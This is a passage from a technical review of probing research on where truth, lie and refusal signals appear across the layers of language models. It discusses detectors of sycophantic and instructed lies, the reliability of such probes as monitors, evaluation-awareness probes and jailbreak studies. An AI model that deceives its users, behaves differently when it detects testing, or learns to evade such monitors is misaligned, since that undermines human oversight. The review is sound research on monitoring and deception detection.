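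Model family is probably not the main reason the depths differ between studies. In Sadeghi and Becker's sweep, truth was easiest to read at 0.44 to 0.50 of the depth in three models from different companies. One of the three was a Qwen model, and its depth was closer to those of the other two than to those of Wu and Wei's older Qwen models.

Whether the signal stays at the same relative depth across model sizes can also depend on the statements tested. In *HalluTracer*, the layers that most often performed best on HaluEval2 were at relative depths of 0.68, 0.73 and 0.70 in the 7, 14 and 32 billion parameter Qwen2.5 models, close to Wu and Wei's figures for the same sizes. On TrueFalse, they were at 0.68, 0.92 and 0.94. The TrueFalse results alone would suggest that the signal moves towards the output as models grow.

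*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* studies whether a probe can detect from a model's activations that the model is being tested. The trend for this property runs the opposite way, with the best layer moving from late in the smaller models to early in the larger ones in both Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2. In Qwen2.5, the best layer's relative depth is therefore fairly steady for one property but shifts for another, so using a small model's best relative depth to choose a layer in a larger model could give a badly wrong result.

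Broader surveys are compatible with almost all of these results. *DePass* (2025) trained truth probes on several Llama and Qwen models, and the probes' accuracy rose with depth, often passing 90 per cent in the "middle-to-late layers". Nordby, Pais and Parrack (2026) probed 12 models, from 0.5 billion to 176 billion parameters, for outputs that the model knows enough to recognize as wrong. In *Linear Probe Accuracy Scales with Model Size and Benefits from Multi-Layer Ensembling*, they report that the best layer varies across both models and tasks.

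### The same layer before and after chat training

Developers train a base model to continue text, then train it further to make a chat model, a step called post-training. Ying and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of four models: Llama with 70 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 14 and 7 billion. They trained probes on one kind of truth, such as facts about the world or about fictional characters, and tested them on the others. For each model, average AUROC was highest at the same layer in the base and chat versions.

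The two smaller pairs are better evidence because the team tested every layer of those models. They tested only every second layer of the 14-billion model and every fifth layer of the 70-billion one, where a shift of a few layers could have gone unnoticed. Both versions of a model also classified the same statements, so a layer that scored well by chance in one version was likely to do so in the other. Even so, when several layers score almost equally, the best layer usually differs between versions, and here it was the same in every pair.

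After the peak, however, scores fell more steeply in the base models than in the chat models, so a probe at a late layer could look adequate on a chat model but poor on its base model.

A shared best layer also doesn't guarantee that an old probe still works. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, probes trained on four kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies, in which the model gives up its own answer to agree with the user, with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version and 0.62 in the chat version. But *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) found that the truthfulness direction is very similar in base and post-trained models and carries over between them, while the refusal direction differs.

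Post-training can also make truth easier for probes to detect. Wu and Wei found that probe error was 13% to 40% lower in the chat versions of the seven Qwen2.5 models than in the base versions. They don't report which layers were best in the chat models, so these seven pairs can't be added to the comparison of depth.

### Training the same model again from scratch

Post-training is a milder test of stability than a new pretraining run, because it starts from the base model's finished weights rather than random ones. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) uses models from DataDecide, a project that pretrained billion-parameter models on 25 mixtures of text, three times each. The three runs on a mixture differ only in the seed that sets the initial weights and the order of the data. For one mixture, the team post-trained each of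 the three base models in the same way with four different seeds, producing twelve chat models.

They used Arditi and colleagues' method to search each model for a refusal direction, taking candidates from 16 layers and seven token positions after the request. The method discards candidates that fail tests of effect, side effects and depth, then keeps the one whose removal most reduces refusal. In the table, layers are numbered from zero and positions backwards from the end of the prompt, so −1 is the last token. An asterisk marks models in which no candidate passed until the researchers dropped the test for side effects.

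| Pretraining run | Post-training seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | layer 9, position −7* | layer 9, position −7* | layer 9, position −7* | layer 10, position −1* |
| 2 | layer 9, position −6 | layer 11, position −2 | layer 9, position −1* | layer 11, position −2 |
| 3 | layer 10, position −7 | layer 11, position −7 | layer 10, position −7 | layer 10, position −7 |

All twelve chosen layers are between 9 and 11, or 0.56 to 0.69 of the model's depth. Two models from different pretraining runs differ by 1.0 layer on average, and two from the same run by 0.8, so a new pretraining run adds very little to the variation that already comes from post-training. The depth test may exaggerate this agreement because it excluded layers deeper than 11. All twelve choices are among the deepest three of the twelve permitted layers, and some might have been deeper without the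 limit.

No single layer and token position passed the tests in most of the models, even though the signal appears at similar depths. To compare the models at the same layer and position, Chang and colleagues used the candidate that passed in the most models, layer 11 at position −2, which passed in only 5 of the 12. The same candidate also passed most often in 72 models trained on the other 24 mixtures, but in only 14 of them. Part of the reason is that the positions selected for individual models range over four different tokens. Researchers who fixed the token in advance could easily mistake a change of token for a change of layer.

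### A layer chosen in advance

The same paper contains one of the few layer claims that researchers wrote down before testing it on new models. Chang and colleagues wanted to know where the refusal direction explains why two pretraining runs refuse different prompts. For each prompt $i$, let $s_i$ be the activation's score along a model's refusal direction and $r_i$ the share of sampled replies in which the model refuses. For two models $A$ and $B$ from different runs, the team measured

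$$\operatorname{corr}_i\left(s_i^A - s_i^B,\; r_i^A - r_i^B\right),$$

corrected for noise in both differences. A value near 1 means that wherever one model scores higher than the other, it also refuses more often.

The team tried every layer and position on the twelve original models. At the last token, the correlation was between 0.58 and 0.62 in layers 11 to 15. At the five earliest positions, it stayed below 0.3 in every layer. They then registered layer 13 at the last token as their prediction and tested it on 72 new pairs of models, trained on the other 24 mixtures. The correlation on these pairs was 0.575, compared with 0.306 at layer 11 and position −2, and layer 13 did better in all 24 mixtures. The usual selection method could not have found layer 13 because the depth test excludes it.

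The result held up for a region of the network more than for a particular layer. In the new pairs, the correlation ranged from 0.575 to 0.601 across layers 13 to 15 and was highest at layer 15. The registered comparison changed both the layer and the token, so the improvement over layer 11 can't be attributed to depth alone.

The prediction held across new pretraining runs and new training data at one model size, but it did not carry over cleanly to smaller models. With 300 million parameters, the correlation was 0.492 at layer 13 and still rising at layer 14. The models with 150 million parameters have only 12 layers, so they have no layer 13. Relative depth did not predict the right layer for them either. The same relative depth would be about layer 10, but the correlation at the last token reached 0.34 only at the final layer.

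### Why directions from separate runs are at right angles

Chang and colleagues also compared the refusal directions at layer 11 and position −2. Models from the same pretraining run had nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.947. Between models from different runs, the average was −0.021 and no pair was further than 0.046 from zero, so their directions were almost exactly at right angles. Two models that work identically could also give this result, so it doesn't prove that the runs represent refusal in unrelated ways.

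Suppose $R$ is a rotation of the activation space. Take a model, replace every activation $h$ with $Rh$, and adjust the weights so that each layer undoes the rotation when it reads and applies it when it writes. Apart from details of normalization, the new model computes exactly the same outputs. A probe with weights $w$ in the old model becomes $Rw$ in the new one, and its scores don't change:

$$(Rw)\cdot(Rh) = w \cdot h.$$

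The AUROC at each layer is therefore unchanged, and so is the layer profile. But $w$ and $Rw$ can be at any angle to each other. In a high-dimensional space, two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular. With about 2,000 numbers per activation, a typical width for a model of this size, their cosine similarity has a standard deviation of about 0.02. The small cosine similarities between runs are what chance would produce if random initial weights gave each run its own orientation, so they carry no information about depth.

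Experiments on other models support this explanation. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) computed mean differences for three properties, including sentiment, at layer 3 of one small Pythia model, and added them unchanged to the activations of models trained with other seeds. This disturbed those models' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as it disturbed the original model's. In a toy network whose runs shared some fixed output weights, a direction tied to those weights did transfer between runs. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) compared vectors for many concepts across separately trained models and found that they approximately match after being aligned by a rotation.

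The runs differ by more than a rotation, though. Rotation doesn't affect scores on the same prompts, so comparing scores is fairer than comparing directions. At layer 11 and position −2, the scores from two models of the same run correlated at 0.93 or more on average, after correction for noise. Across runs, the correlation was between 0.42 and 0.67. The runs represent refusal at similar depths but rank individual prompts somewhat differently.

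The same layer can even yield a different property when a model is pretrained again. As a control, Chang and colleagues computed a "harm direction" at layer 13 from the same kinds of requests, but read it at the last token of the request. In 71 of 75 pretraining runs, that direction mostly tracked which token the request ended with, which explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in scores. Of the requests used to compute the direction, 84 per cent of the harmful ones ended in a word, compared with 19 per cent of the harmless ones. In the other four runs, the final token explained only 3 to 5 per cent of the variation, and it is unknown what the direction tracked instead. Scores from two typical runs with the same training mixture correlated at 0.99, but scores from a typical run and an unusual one correlated at only 0.13 to 0.18, even though the layer, method and training text were also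 the same.

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of layer profiles for truth across pretraining seeds, although suitable models exist. DataDecide offers 75 runs at a billion parameters, and the PolyPythias project retrained small Pythia models with several seeds. Small models should be adequate, since Wu and Wei could read truth from a half-billion-parameter model with an AUROC of about 0.74. They also followed truth probes through the pretraining of OLMo-3, whose developers release intermediate versions. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the probe's error fell from 0.286 after 10,000 steps to 0.151 at the end of the first stage. But those versions all come from one run, and the paper reports their scores without their best layers. The evidence that truth has a steady relative depth in Qwen2.5 therefore comes from one released model at each size, and nobody knows how far the peak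 would move if Alibaba trained the same model again.

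## Does the best layer change with the dataset and the prompt?

With the model fixed, the best layer also varies with the input. For ordinary factual sentences, it moves within a broad middle region, usually with little loss in AUROC. For sentences that require counting or arithmetic, truth becomes readable at much later layers. Just adding the word "not" does the most damage. It makes a near-perfect probe from an early layer wrong almost every time, while a similar probe from a middle layer keeps working.

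### From one fact to three operations

Poulis and colleagues built nine sets of statements that take progressively more work to check. All six factual sets rely on the same knowledge of which city is in which country, so the harder statements do not require more obscure facts. In the three arithmetic sets, false answers are off by 1 to 10.

| Task | Example of a true statement | Where the label becomes readable |
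|---|---|---|
| One fact | The city of Boston is in the United States. | Early to middle layers |
| One negated fact | The city of Boston is not in Australia. | Early to middle layers |
| Two joined facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. | Early to middle layers |
| Counting over two cities | Exactly 2 of these cities are in France: Paris, Marseille. | Early to middle layers |
| Counting over five cities | Exactly 2 of these cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. | Late layers |
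| Counting twice over six cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany and 1 in Greece: Boston, Athens, Paris, Berlin, Munich, Beijing. | Late layers |
| One operation | 37 + 15 = 52 | Late layers |
| Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | Late layers |
| Three operations | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 | Late layers |

The team trained a logistic regression at every layer of four chat models, two Llama and two Gemma. Layer numbers here are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. Probes were near perfect on single facts well before layer 12, but at that layer the AUROC for one-operation sums was still about 0.65. Each test set has at least 300 statements, so a gap that large can't be due to chance.

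A model can solve a counting task over two cities without counting, by checking each city separately, just as it would for two joined facts. When the team lengthened the list to three cities, the AUROC dropped from about 1.0 towards 0.8. Adding a fourth and fifth city made little further difference, even though it made the sentences longer still, so sentence length probably doesn't explain the drop.

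Poulis and colleagues did not test whether the models could solve these tasks. If Llama can't reliably count cities, a low probe score in the late layers may mean that the model never works out the answer, in which case the layer profile is weak evidence of where it represents truth. This is less of a concern for the one-operation sums, because probes read them well in the later layers.

The probe's direction also takes several layers to settle. For the four tasks that become readable early, probes from different early layers point in different directions, while probes from late layers point in similar ones. The direction settles at the layer where the AUROC jumps for sums with one or two operations, but it never clearly settles for sums with three operations or for the longer lists. The variance ratio also peaks at different layers for different tasks, so the rule that gave layer 12 in two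 earlier studies can give another layer when the statements change.

### Why "not" turns a probe backwards

Poulis and colleagues trained probes on affirmative single facts at each layer and tested them on negated facts. In layers 4 to 10, the AUROC was close to 0, meaning that the probes ranked nearly every false negated statement above nearly every true one. In the middle layers, the probes classified both affirmative and negated statements well.

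A score near 0 means that the probe detects something closely tied to truth, but that "not" reverses the tie. One candidate is whether the city belongs to the country named in the sentence:

| Statement | True? | Do city and country match? |
|---|---|---|
| Boston is in the United States | Yes | Yes |
| Boston is in Australia | No | No |
| Boston is not in Australia | Yes | No |
| Boston is not in the United States | No | Yes |

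A probe that detects only the match is right about every affirmative statement and wrong about every negated one. A probe might instead detect how much probability the model assigns to the sentence. In the discussion below the online study *How well do truth probes generalise?* (2024), one of the researchers behind *The Geometry of Truth* reported that the correlation between truth and probability in LLaMA-2-70B was −0.63 for negated statements about cities.

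*Truth is Universal* describes this kind of reversal with two directions. Let $\tau$ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $p$ be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The average activation of each of the four groups is then

$$\bar{h}(\tau, p) = \mu_p + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P.$$

The general direction $t_G$ tracks truth however the sentence is phrased. The polarity direction $t_P$ tracks truth in affirmative statements and falsehood in negated ones, like the match in the table. The mean difference is $2(t_G + t_P)$ for affirmative statements and $2(t_G - t_P)$ for negated ones. If a researcher trains a mean-difference probe on affirmative statements and applies it to negated ones, the gap between the average scores of true and false statements is proportional to

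$$(t_G + t_P) \cdot (t_G - t_P) = \lVert t_G \rVert^2 - \lVert t_P \rVert^2.$$

The probe works on negated statements if the general direction is longer than the polarity direction, but if it is shorter, the probe labels true negated statements as false and false ones as true.

Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variance each direction explains. At layer 7, the polarity direction explains about 0.38 and the general direction about 0.1. If these shares are roughly proportional to the directions' squared lengths, the probe should misclassify most negated statements at that layer, and it does. At layer 12, each direction explains about 0.33, which would put a mean-difference probe near chance on negated statements. By layer 16, the general direction explains more of the variance and the polarity direction less. The team's probes were logistic regressions, which need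 not follow this calculation exactly, but their accuracy recovered in about the same part of the network.

*Truth is Universal* also analysed layer 12, in the closely related Llama-3-8B. A plane with two equally strong directions describes that layer well, but the polarity direction dominates five layers earlier and the general direction four layers later. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the plane reflects a stage in how the model processes a sentence, not a universal property of truth directions. *Truth is Universal* found the same plane in other model families, but that may be because it analysed only one layer per model and its rule for choosing the layer picked out the same stage each time.

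Layer 12 can still be useful, because whether a probe there works on negated statements depends on its training data as well as on the layer. If the data contain equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, the polarity terms cancel in the mean difference, leaving only $2t_G$. *Truth is Universal* trained its classifier on both kinds and reports 94 per cent accuracy on simple statements.

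Layers 8 and 20 look equally good when tested only on affirmative statements, and no amount of extra affirmative data would have shown that one of them fails on statements containing "not". This instability is much more serious than a tie between layers that behave alike, and it matters to anyone who relies on a probe to monitor a model.

### Asking the model for a verdict

Most truth studies give the model a bare statement. Poulis and colleagues also tried putting "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it, and they tested three other instructions, including one that asked for a verdict of true or false. The label became readable under every prompt, but for some tasks this happened at a later layer, most clearly for counting over two cities, and for some the highest score fell. For three-operation sums with the "Is the following correct?" prompt, the AUROC at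 layer 25 was only 0.59.

Adding the question changed the truth direction more than it changed the layer where that direction appeared. For single, negated and joined facts, the directions with and without the question were almost at right angles. For counting and arithmetic, they were also far apart in the early and middle layers but became more similar in the last ones. The differently worded instructions all produced similar directions.

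As a result, probes trained on bare statements did not transfer reliably to the same statements with the question. For single and negated facts, the AUROC dropped sharply at particular layers. For all three counting tasks, it stayed well below its level on bare statements. A layer chosen using bare statements can therefore be a poor choice when a prompt is added, even if the facts are the same.

Adding a question also changes the last token, the length and the final cue, so the team tested these separately. Replacing the colon after "Answer" with a full stop made little difference. Keeping the question but removing "Answer:" gave directions close to those for bare statements. The team also kept "Answer:" and replaced the question with a line of the same length, either "Read the following sentence" or the nonsense phrase "Green table running bright". These lines changed the direction too,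 but less than the questions about truth did.

A likely explanation is that "Answer:" changes what the model has to predict at the token where the probe reads. After a bare statement, the next word could begin almost any sentence, but after "Answer:" it should be the verdict. The model has to gather that verdict from the statement and prepare to output it, which could take extra layers. Wu and Wei also read a token that comes after the statement, and their best layers were late. The experiments of Poulis and colleagues make it more plausible that the choice of token partly explains those late layers, but they varied the wording around the statement and always read the final token.

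A prompt can also help probes generalize to other tasks. At layer 25, a probe trained on one-operation sums had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the three simplest factual tasks without an instruction and 1.0 with one. For a probe trained on two-operation sums, the instruction raised the average from a weak score to 0.96. In the Gemma models, the gain appeared mainly for probes trained on counting. The two control lines did not produce this gain, so the gain seems to depend on asking about correctness.

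Background information changes the direction too. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, gave four models a claim, with or without a relevant passage, and asked them to continue with an answer that supported or refuted it. For each claim, they took the activation from which the model was about to produce a true answer and subtracted the one for a false answer. They then measured the angle between the difference with context, $v_{\text{c}}$, and without it, $v_{\text{nc}}$:

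$$\theta^{(\ell)} = \arccos\left(\frac{v_{\text{c}}^{(\ell)} \cdot v_{\text{nc}}^{(\ell)}}{\lVert v_{\text{c}}^{(\ell)} \rVert\, \lVert v_{\text{nc}}^{(\ell)} \rVert}\right).$$

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two differences were nearly at right angles in the early layers. They began to converge around layer 9 and were most alike near layer 15, but they were never identical. In the two smaller models, the closest match came later, between layers 20 and 25. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned in training produced larger angles than passages that agreed with it. In three of the four models, the angle for contradictory passages grew again in the later layers.

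The right angles in the early layers are weak evidence that context changes how truth is represented there. If the model has not yet processed the answer choice at that token, both differences consist mostly of unrelated detail and would be nearly perpendicular by chance. The convergence in the middle layers is more informative because it is very unlikely to happen by chance. But it applies only to claims where the model followed the instructions both with and without the passage. When the passage was contradictory, Llama followed them in both cases only about half the time.

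Prompt length may also matter. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, found that truth directions transfer well between short conversations that end on a lie, but poorly to longer formats.

### Typos, translation and word order

*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* changes how statements are written without changing their meaning. The researchers added up to five typos, inserted stray punctuation, reordered sentences to match the speech of the *Star Wars* character Yoda, and translated them into French and Spanish. They also negated statements, which reverses the true/false label. After each change, they trained a new probe on the altered text, so a low score could not result from testing an old probe on unfamiliar wording.

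Probes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on Azaria and Mitchell's unaltered statements. Typos, punctuation changes and odd word order lowered the score, and it fell more when the model assigned the changed text a lower probability. Translation lowered the score even further, although the translated text was no less probable to the model. On MMLU, a benchmark of school and university exam questions, the score fell about as steeply for questions the model had answered correctly as for the whole set.

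Negation had no effect on the AUROC, which the researchers take as a sign that the model's representation of truth is robust to negation. That conclusion looks too strong given the reversed probes of Poulis and colleagues. At layer 7, a probe retrained on negated statements could also score near 1.0 by learning the reversed direction. A high score after retraining shows only that some direction separates true statements from false ones. To test whether it is the same direction, researchers have to apply a probe trained on the original statements to the negated ones without retraining it.

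The study also does not show whether the best layer changes when the wording does. For nearly every model, it considered only six layers: 16, 20, 24, 28, the eighth from the end, and the last. It chose the best of these on the original wording and used that layer for the altered text. Some of the decline could therefore come from the signal moving to another layer. For instance, a model might need a few extra layers to recognize a misspelled word before it can represent whether the sentence is true. This is a particular concern for Llama 3.1 70B, whose scores fell most steeply. It has 80 layers, and the study tested none between layer 28 and the eighth from the end. Testing every layer on the altered text would show whether the best layer moved.

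### Four datasets and three compressed models

*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) gives full layer profiles for three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, compressed by storing each weight in 4 bits. The datasets are TruthfulQA, HaluEval-QA (answers to questions that come with a passage of evidence), FEVER (claims that Wikipedia supports or refutes) and a synthetic set of simple facts, such as capitals and chemical symbols. Each table cell shows the best layer for a linear probe, with its AUROC in brackets.

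| Dataset | Llama-3.1-8B, 32 layers | Mistral-7B, 32 layers | Qwen2.5-7B, 28 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 13 (0.914) | 16 (0.904) | 19 (0.915) |
| HaluEval-QA | 15 (0.998) | 18 (0.998) | 19 (0.997) |
| FEVER | 17 (0.955) | 14 (0.960) | 20 (0.921) |
| Synthetic | 32 (1.000) | 18 (0.998) | 17 (1.000) |

For Llama, the best layer ranges from layer 13 to the last layer, but most of this variation means little. On the synthetic set, several late layers score about 1.0, and Aiersilan calls the choice among them arbitrary. The set's 400 statements draw on only 78 facts, so a probe may be tested on facts from its own training set. On HaluEval-QA, Llama's AUROC is about 0.998 from layer 12 to layer 24.

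The other differences could easily be chance too. Each test set has only about 80 items, so an AUROC of 0.914 has a standard error of 0.033. FEVER's best layer comes four layers later than TruthfulQA's in Llama, one layer later in Qwen and two layers earlier in Mistral. If FEVER needed more processing than TruthfulQA, its best layer should come later in every model. Switching to a small neural network moved Qwen's best layer for HaluEval-QA from 19 to 25 but raised the AUROC by only 0.001.

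Aiersilan estimates that using one fixed layer per model, around 15 for Llama, 16 for Mistral and 20 for Qwen, would lower AUROC by at most 0.02 on any of the datasets, which is less than one standard error on TruthfulQA. This is consistent with Poulis and colleagues finding late readings for sums and long lists, because none of Aiersilan's datasets is built around counting or arithmetic. The best layer seems to depend more on what the model has to compute than on the topic or source of the sentences.

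### One model, many reported layers

Llama-3-8B and its successor Llama-3.1-8B both have 32 layers and appear in enough truth studies for a direct comparison.

| Study | Version | Statements | Layer | What singled the layer out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Truth is Universal* | 3, chat | Affirmative and negated facts | 12 | Highest variance ratio |
| Bao and colleagues | 3.1, base | Plain, negated and joined facts | 12 | Highest variance ratio |
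| Sadeghi and Becker | 3.1, chat | TruthfulQA | 14 | Highest AUROC of ten layers |
| Aiersilan | 3.1, chat, 4-bit | TruthfulQA | 13 | Highest AUROC |
| Aiersilan | 3.1, chat, 4-bit | HaluEval-QA | 15 | Highest AUROC |
| Aiersilan | 3.1, chat, 4-bit | FEVER | 17 | Highest AUROC |
| Aiersilan | 3.1, chat, 4-bit | Synthetic facts | 32 | Highest AUROC, tied at the ceiling |
| Adarsh and colleagues | 3.1, chat | Claims with and without context | About 15 | Context changes the direction least |
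| *HalluTracer* | 3.1 | HELM | 13 | Won most often in five rounds |
| *HalluTracer* | 3.1 | TrueFalse | 21 | Won most often in five rounds |
| *HalluTracer* | 3.1 | HaluEval2 | 28 | Won most often in five rounds |
| Poulis and colleagues | 3.1, chat | All nine tasks | 25 | Used to compare transfer between tasks |

The reported layers range from 12 to 32, but the researchers were answering different questions. Poulis and colleagues chose layer 25 to compare tasks that become readable at different depths. *HalluTracer* reads single attention heads, while most of the other studies read the residual stream. The numbering also differs. Aiersilan's layer 13 is the activation after 13 layers, whereas Sadeghi and Becker count from zero, so their layer 14 is the activation after 15 layers.

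The remaining layers all lie between 12 and 17 after excluding the comparison layer, the tie at the ceiling and the attention heads. That is fairly good agreement for studies with such different sentences and selection rules. But the exclusions make the agreement look somewhat better than it is, since it is easy to find reasons to exclude a result after seeing that it is an outlier. The two studies that report layer 12 used the same rule on similar statements, so they are weaker evidence than two independent results. The fairest comparison is on TruthfulQA, where two studies measured AUROC in the same chat model. Their best layers are two apart once the numbering is aligned.

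### A shared middle region

The results agree more clearly for Qwen2.5-7B. Wu and Wei found that layer 19 of 28 was best, using facts from a large database. *HalluTracer* selected layer 19 most often on two of its three datasets, while on the third a different layer was best in each round. Aiersilan's four datasets gave layers 19, 19, 20 and 17. Differences in layer numbering may shift some of these by one, but the three studies found nearly the same best layer using different sentences and even different parts of the model's activations.

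The best layers come later in Qwen than in Llama. On the three natural datasets in Aiersilan's study, they lie between 0.41 and 0.53 of Llama's depth and between 0.68 and 0.71 of Qwen's. Aiersilan gave both models the same items, so the dataset can't explain the difference. The late peaks that Wu and Wei reported may therefore be partly due to the Qwen2.5 models themselves, although Sadeghi and Becker found an earlier peak in a newer Qwen model.

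Aiersilan's profiles and Sadeghi and Becker's sweep both suggest that, within a model, using one well-chosen layer throughout loses little accuracy on ordinary sentences. But both studies tested probes on the kind of data they were trained on, and probes on early layers can do well there yet fail on sentences containing "not".

*How well do truth probes generalise?* provides a tougher test because it scores probes on datasets they were not trained on. The study trained about 1,500 probes on Llama-2-13b-chat, combining 18 datasets, eight training methods and ten layers. Each probe's score was its accuracy on a new dataset divided by the accuracy of the best probe trained on that dataset. Probes at layer 9 and earlier transferred poorly. From layer 13 on, 36 per cent of probes scored above 80 per cent. The best probe overall, a mean-difference probe at layer 21 of 40, averaged 92.8 per cent,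 and probes at other layers did nearly as well.

The measure inflates scores on hard datasets. If the best direct probe is right only 60 per cent of the time on a two-choice question, guessing recovers 83 per cent of its accuracy. But this inflation applies equally at every layer, so it can't explain why the early layers did worse. Transfer begins to work between 0.23 and 0.33 of the depth in this model. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes trained on affirmative facts were still backwards on negated ones at layer 10, or 0.31 of the depth. Both results suggest avoiding roughly the first third of the network, even when probes there score perfectly on their own data.

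Probes on Llama 3.3 70B are usable across a wide range of layers, and the training data can affect which layer is chosen. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* selected a layer for each of ten probes on this 80-layer model. Five of the layers are between 18 and 22, and the other five are between 31 and 36. All ten probes are on the same model, so the gap comes from the training data, the probe methods and the rules for choosing the layer, or from chance. Some of the probes are also meant to detect lies instead of false statements, and that difference in labels could affect the layer too.

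## Does the best layer depend on what is labelled as truth, deception or refusal?

The best layer can depend on the label, but studies seldom isolate this effect because they tend to change the prompts or the token along with the label. The label more clearly affects what a probe measures. If two labels agree on every training example, the data don't determine which one the probe will track on new examples, and the outcome can differ between layers. In one experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, truth probes were perfect at layers 10 to 13 and exactly backwards at layers 18 to 21.

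### One statement, five labels

Papers on truth and honesty in language models use at least five different labels:

- the statement is true
- the model's own answer is correct
- the answer is the one the prompt asks for
- the model intends to mislead
- the statement is neither true nor false as far as the model knows

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, define the last of these by what a model has learned, $K$. A statement $\phi$ is "neither" if $P(\phi \mid K)$ and $P(\text{not } \phi \mid K)$ both fall below a threshold. One of their examples is "The city of Bissau is in Congo", which is false, since Bissau is in Guinea-Bissau. Suppose a model has to judge it with one word:

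| Situation | Statement | Answer | As the prompt asks? | Intends to mislead? | For the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest prompt, answers "False" | False | Correct | Yes | No | False |
| Prompt asks for a lie, answers "True" | False | Incorrect | Yes | Yes | False |
| Prompt asks for a lie, answers "False" anyway | False | Correct | No | No | False |
| Honest prompt, has never met the name Bissau, guesses "True" | False | Incorrect | No | No | Neither |

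The statement is false in every row, while the other labels vary. Under honest prompts, an answer is correct exactly when it is the one the prompt asks for, so a dataset with only honest prompts cannot separate correctness from compliance with the prompt. Intent is the hardest label to observe, and researchers usually use the prompt's instruction in its place.

### Which kinds of truth share a direction

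Ying and colleagues tested whether probes for one kind of truth in Llama-3.3-70B also work on other kinds. They used statements about definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics, as well as two kinds of lies. In the sycophantic lies, the model drops its answer to a science question to agree with a supposed expert. In the "expectation-inverted" lies, the model is told to play a dishonest person, so true statements count as lies.

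Every probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind of data, and probes trained on one of the five kinds of truth worked well on the others. But those probes had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on the two kinds of lying. A probe trained on the expectation-inverted set scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth. This is far below chance, which makes sense because its training labels counted true sentences as lies.

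A probe trained on all the sets together did well on each of them, so a single direction can separate all these labels at layer 33. This is weaker evidence that the model has one general notion of truth, because the combined probe may add up several narrower directions. Ying and colleagues raise this possibility, and their steering results fit it. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering along directions specific to one kind of truth raised the log-probability of correct answers relative to wrong ones by 0.05 on average, while steering along the general direction lowered it by 0.07. The test questions were all factual, which favours directions found on factual data.

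To find directions specific to one kind of truth, the team first removed the general ones. If $v$ is a general direction of length 1, each activation $h$ becomes

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v,$$

and a new probe has to find something else. After several rounds, the probes could still classify their own kind of truth accurately but were near chance on the others. Some of these leftover directions may reflect quirks of wording, since a language model wrote most of the statements. Still, the results explain how earlier papers could report both a universal truth direction and separate ones, depending on how they trained their probes.

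The angle between two probes turned out to be a poor guide to whether they measure the same thing. Probes for definitions and for facts had a cosine similarity near zero, yet the definition probe scored 0.99 on facts. Ying and colleagues got much better predictions from a version that weights each direction by how much the test activations vary along it:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}},$$

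where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the test activations. This explained 98 per cent of the variation in transfer scores, against 56 per cent for the ordinary cosine. The formula equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, so its success is not very surprising: a probe whose scores correlate strongly with those of a near-perfect probe must be accurate too. It does mean that a right angle between the directions for two labels is weak evidence that the model represents them separately.

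The study provides less evidence about layers, because the team used layer 33 for every label. In most of the models they tested, transfer between those kinds and sycophantic lying peaked twice, in the middle layers and in the late ones. A researcher who chose a layer for sycophancy alone might therefore pick a much later one.

### Honest and deceptive instructions

Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, changed only the instruction given with each statement. They told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to judge the statement honestly, to judge it incorrectly, or just to judge whether it was true. Probes at the last token before the answer predicted the "True" or "False" that the instruction required. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the classifier from *Truth is Universal*.

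| Layer | Llama, honest | Llama, neutral | Llama, deceptive | Gemma, honest | Gemma, neutral | Gemma, deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.9 | 52.0 | 52.5 | 49.2 | 49.8 | 48.4 |
| 12 | 69.7 | 69.8 | 69.1 | 51.7 | 51.7 | 53.0 |
| 15 | 80.0 | 84.9 | 80.4 | 54.8 | 54.3 | 54.1 |
| 16 | 82.6 | 85.6 | 79.2 | 57.5 | 56.5 | 57.6 |
| 17 | 83.6 | 85.4 | 79.8 | 60.8 | 58.8 | 60.2 |
| 20 | 83.1 | 83.6 | 78.7 | 78.8 | 82.8 | 76.5 |
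| 24 | 82.1 | 83.2 | 78.5 | 85.3 | 83.2 | 87.1 |
| 26 | 82.0 | 83.3 | 78.3 | 86.1 | 86.1 | 85.2 |
| 28 | 81.4 | 82.9 | 76.8 | 85.8 | 85.0 | 86.4 |
| 32 | 81.6 | 83.9 | 77.9 | 85.7 | 85.0 | 74.6 |

In Llama, the best layers are 17, 16 and 15 for the honest, neutral and deceptive instructions. Using layer 16 for all three would lower accuracy by at most 1.2 points. The best layers for logistic regression are more scattered, at 29, 29 and 21 in Gemma, but its accuracy at those layers has a spread of 4 to 6 points, so the eight-layer gap is weak evidence of a real difference.

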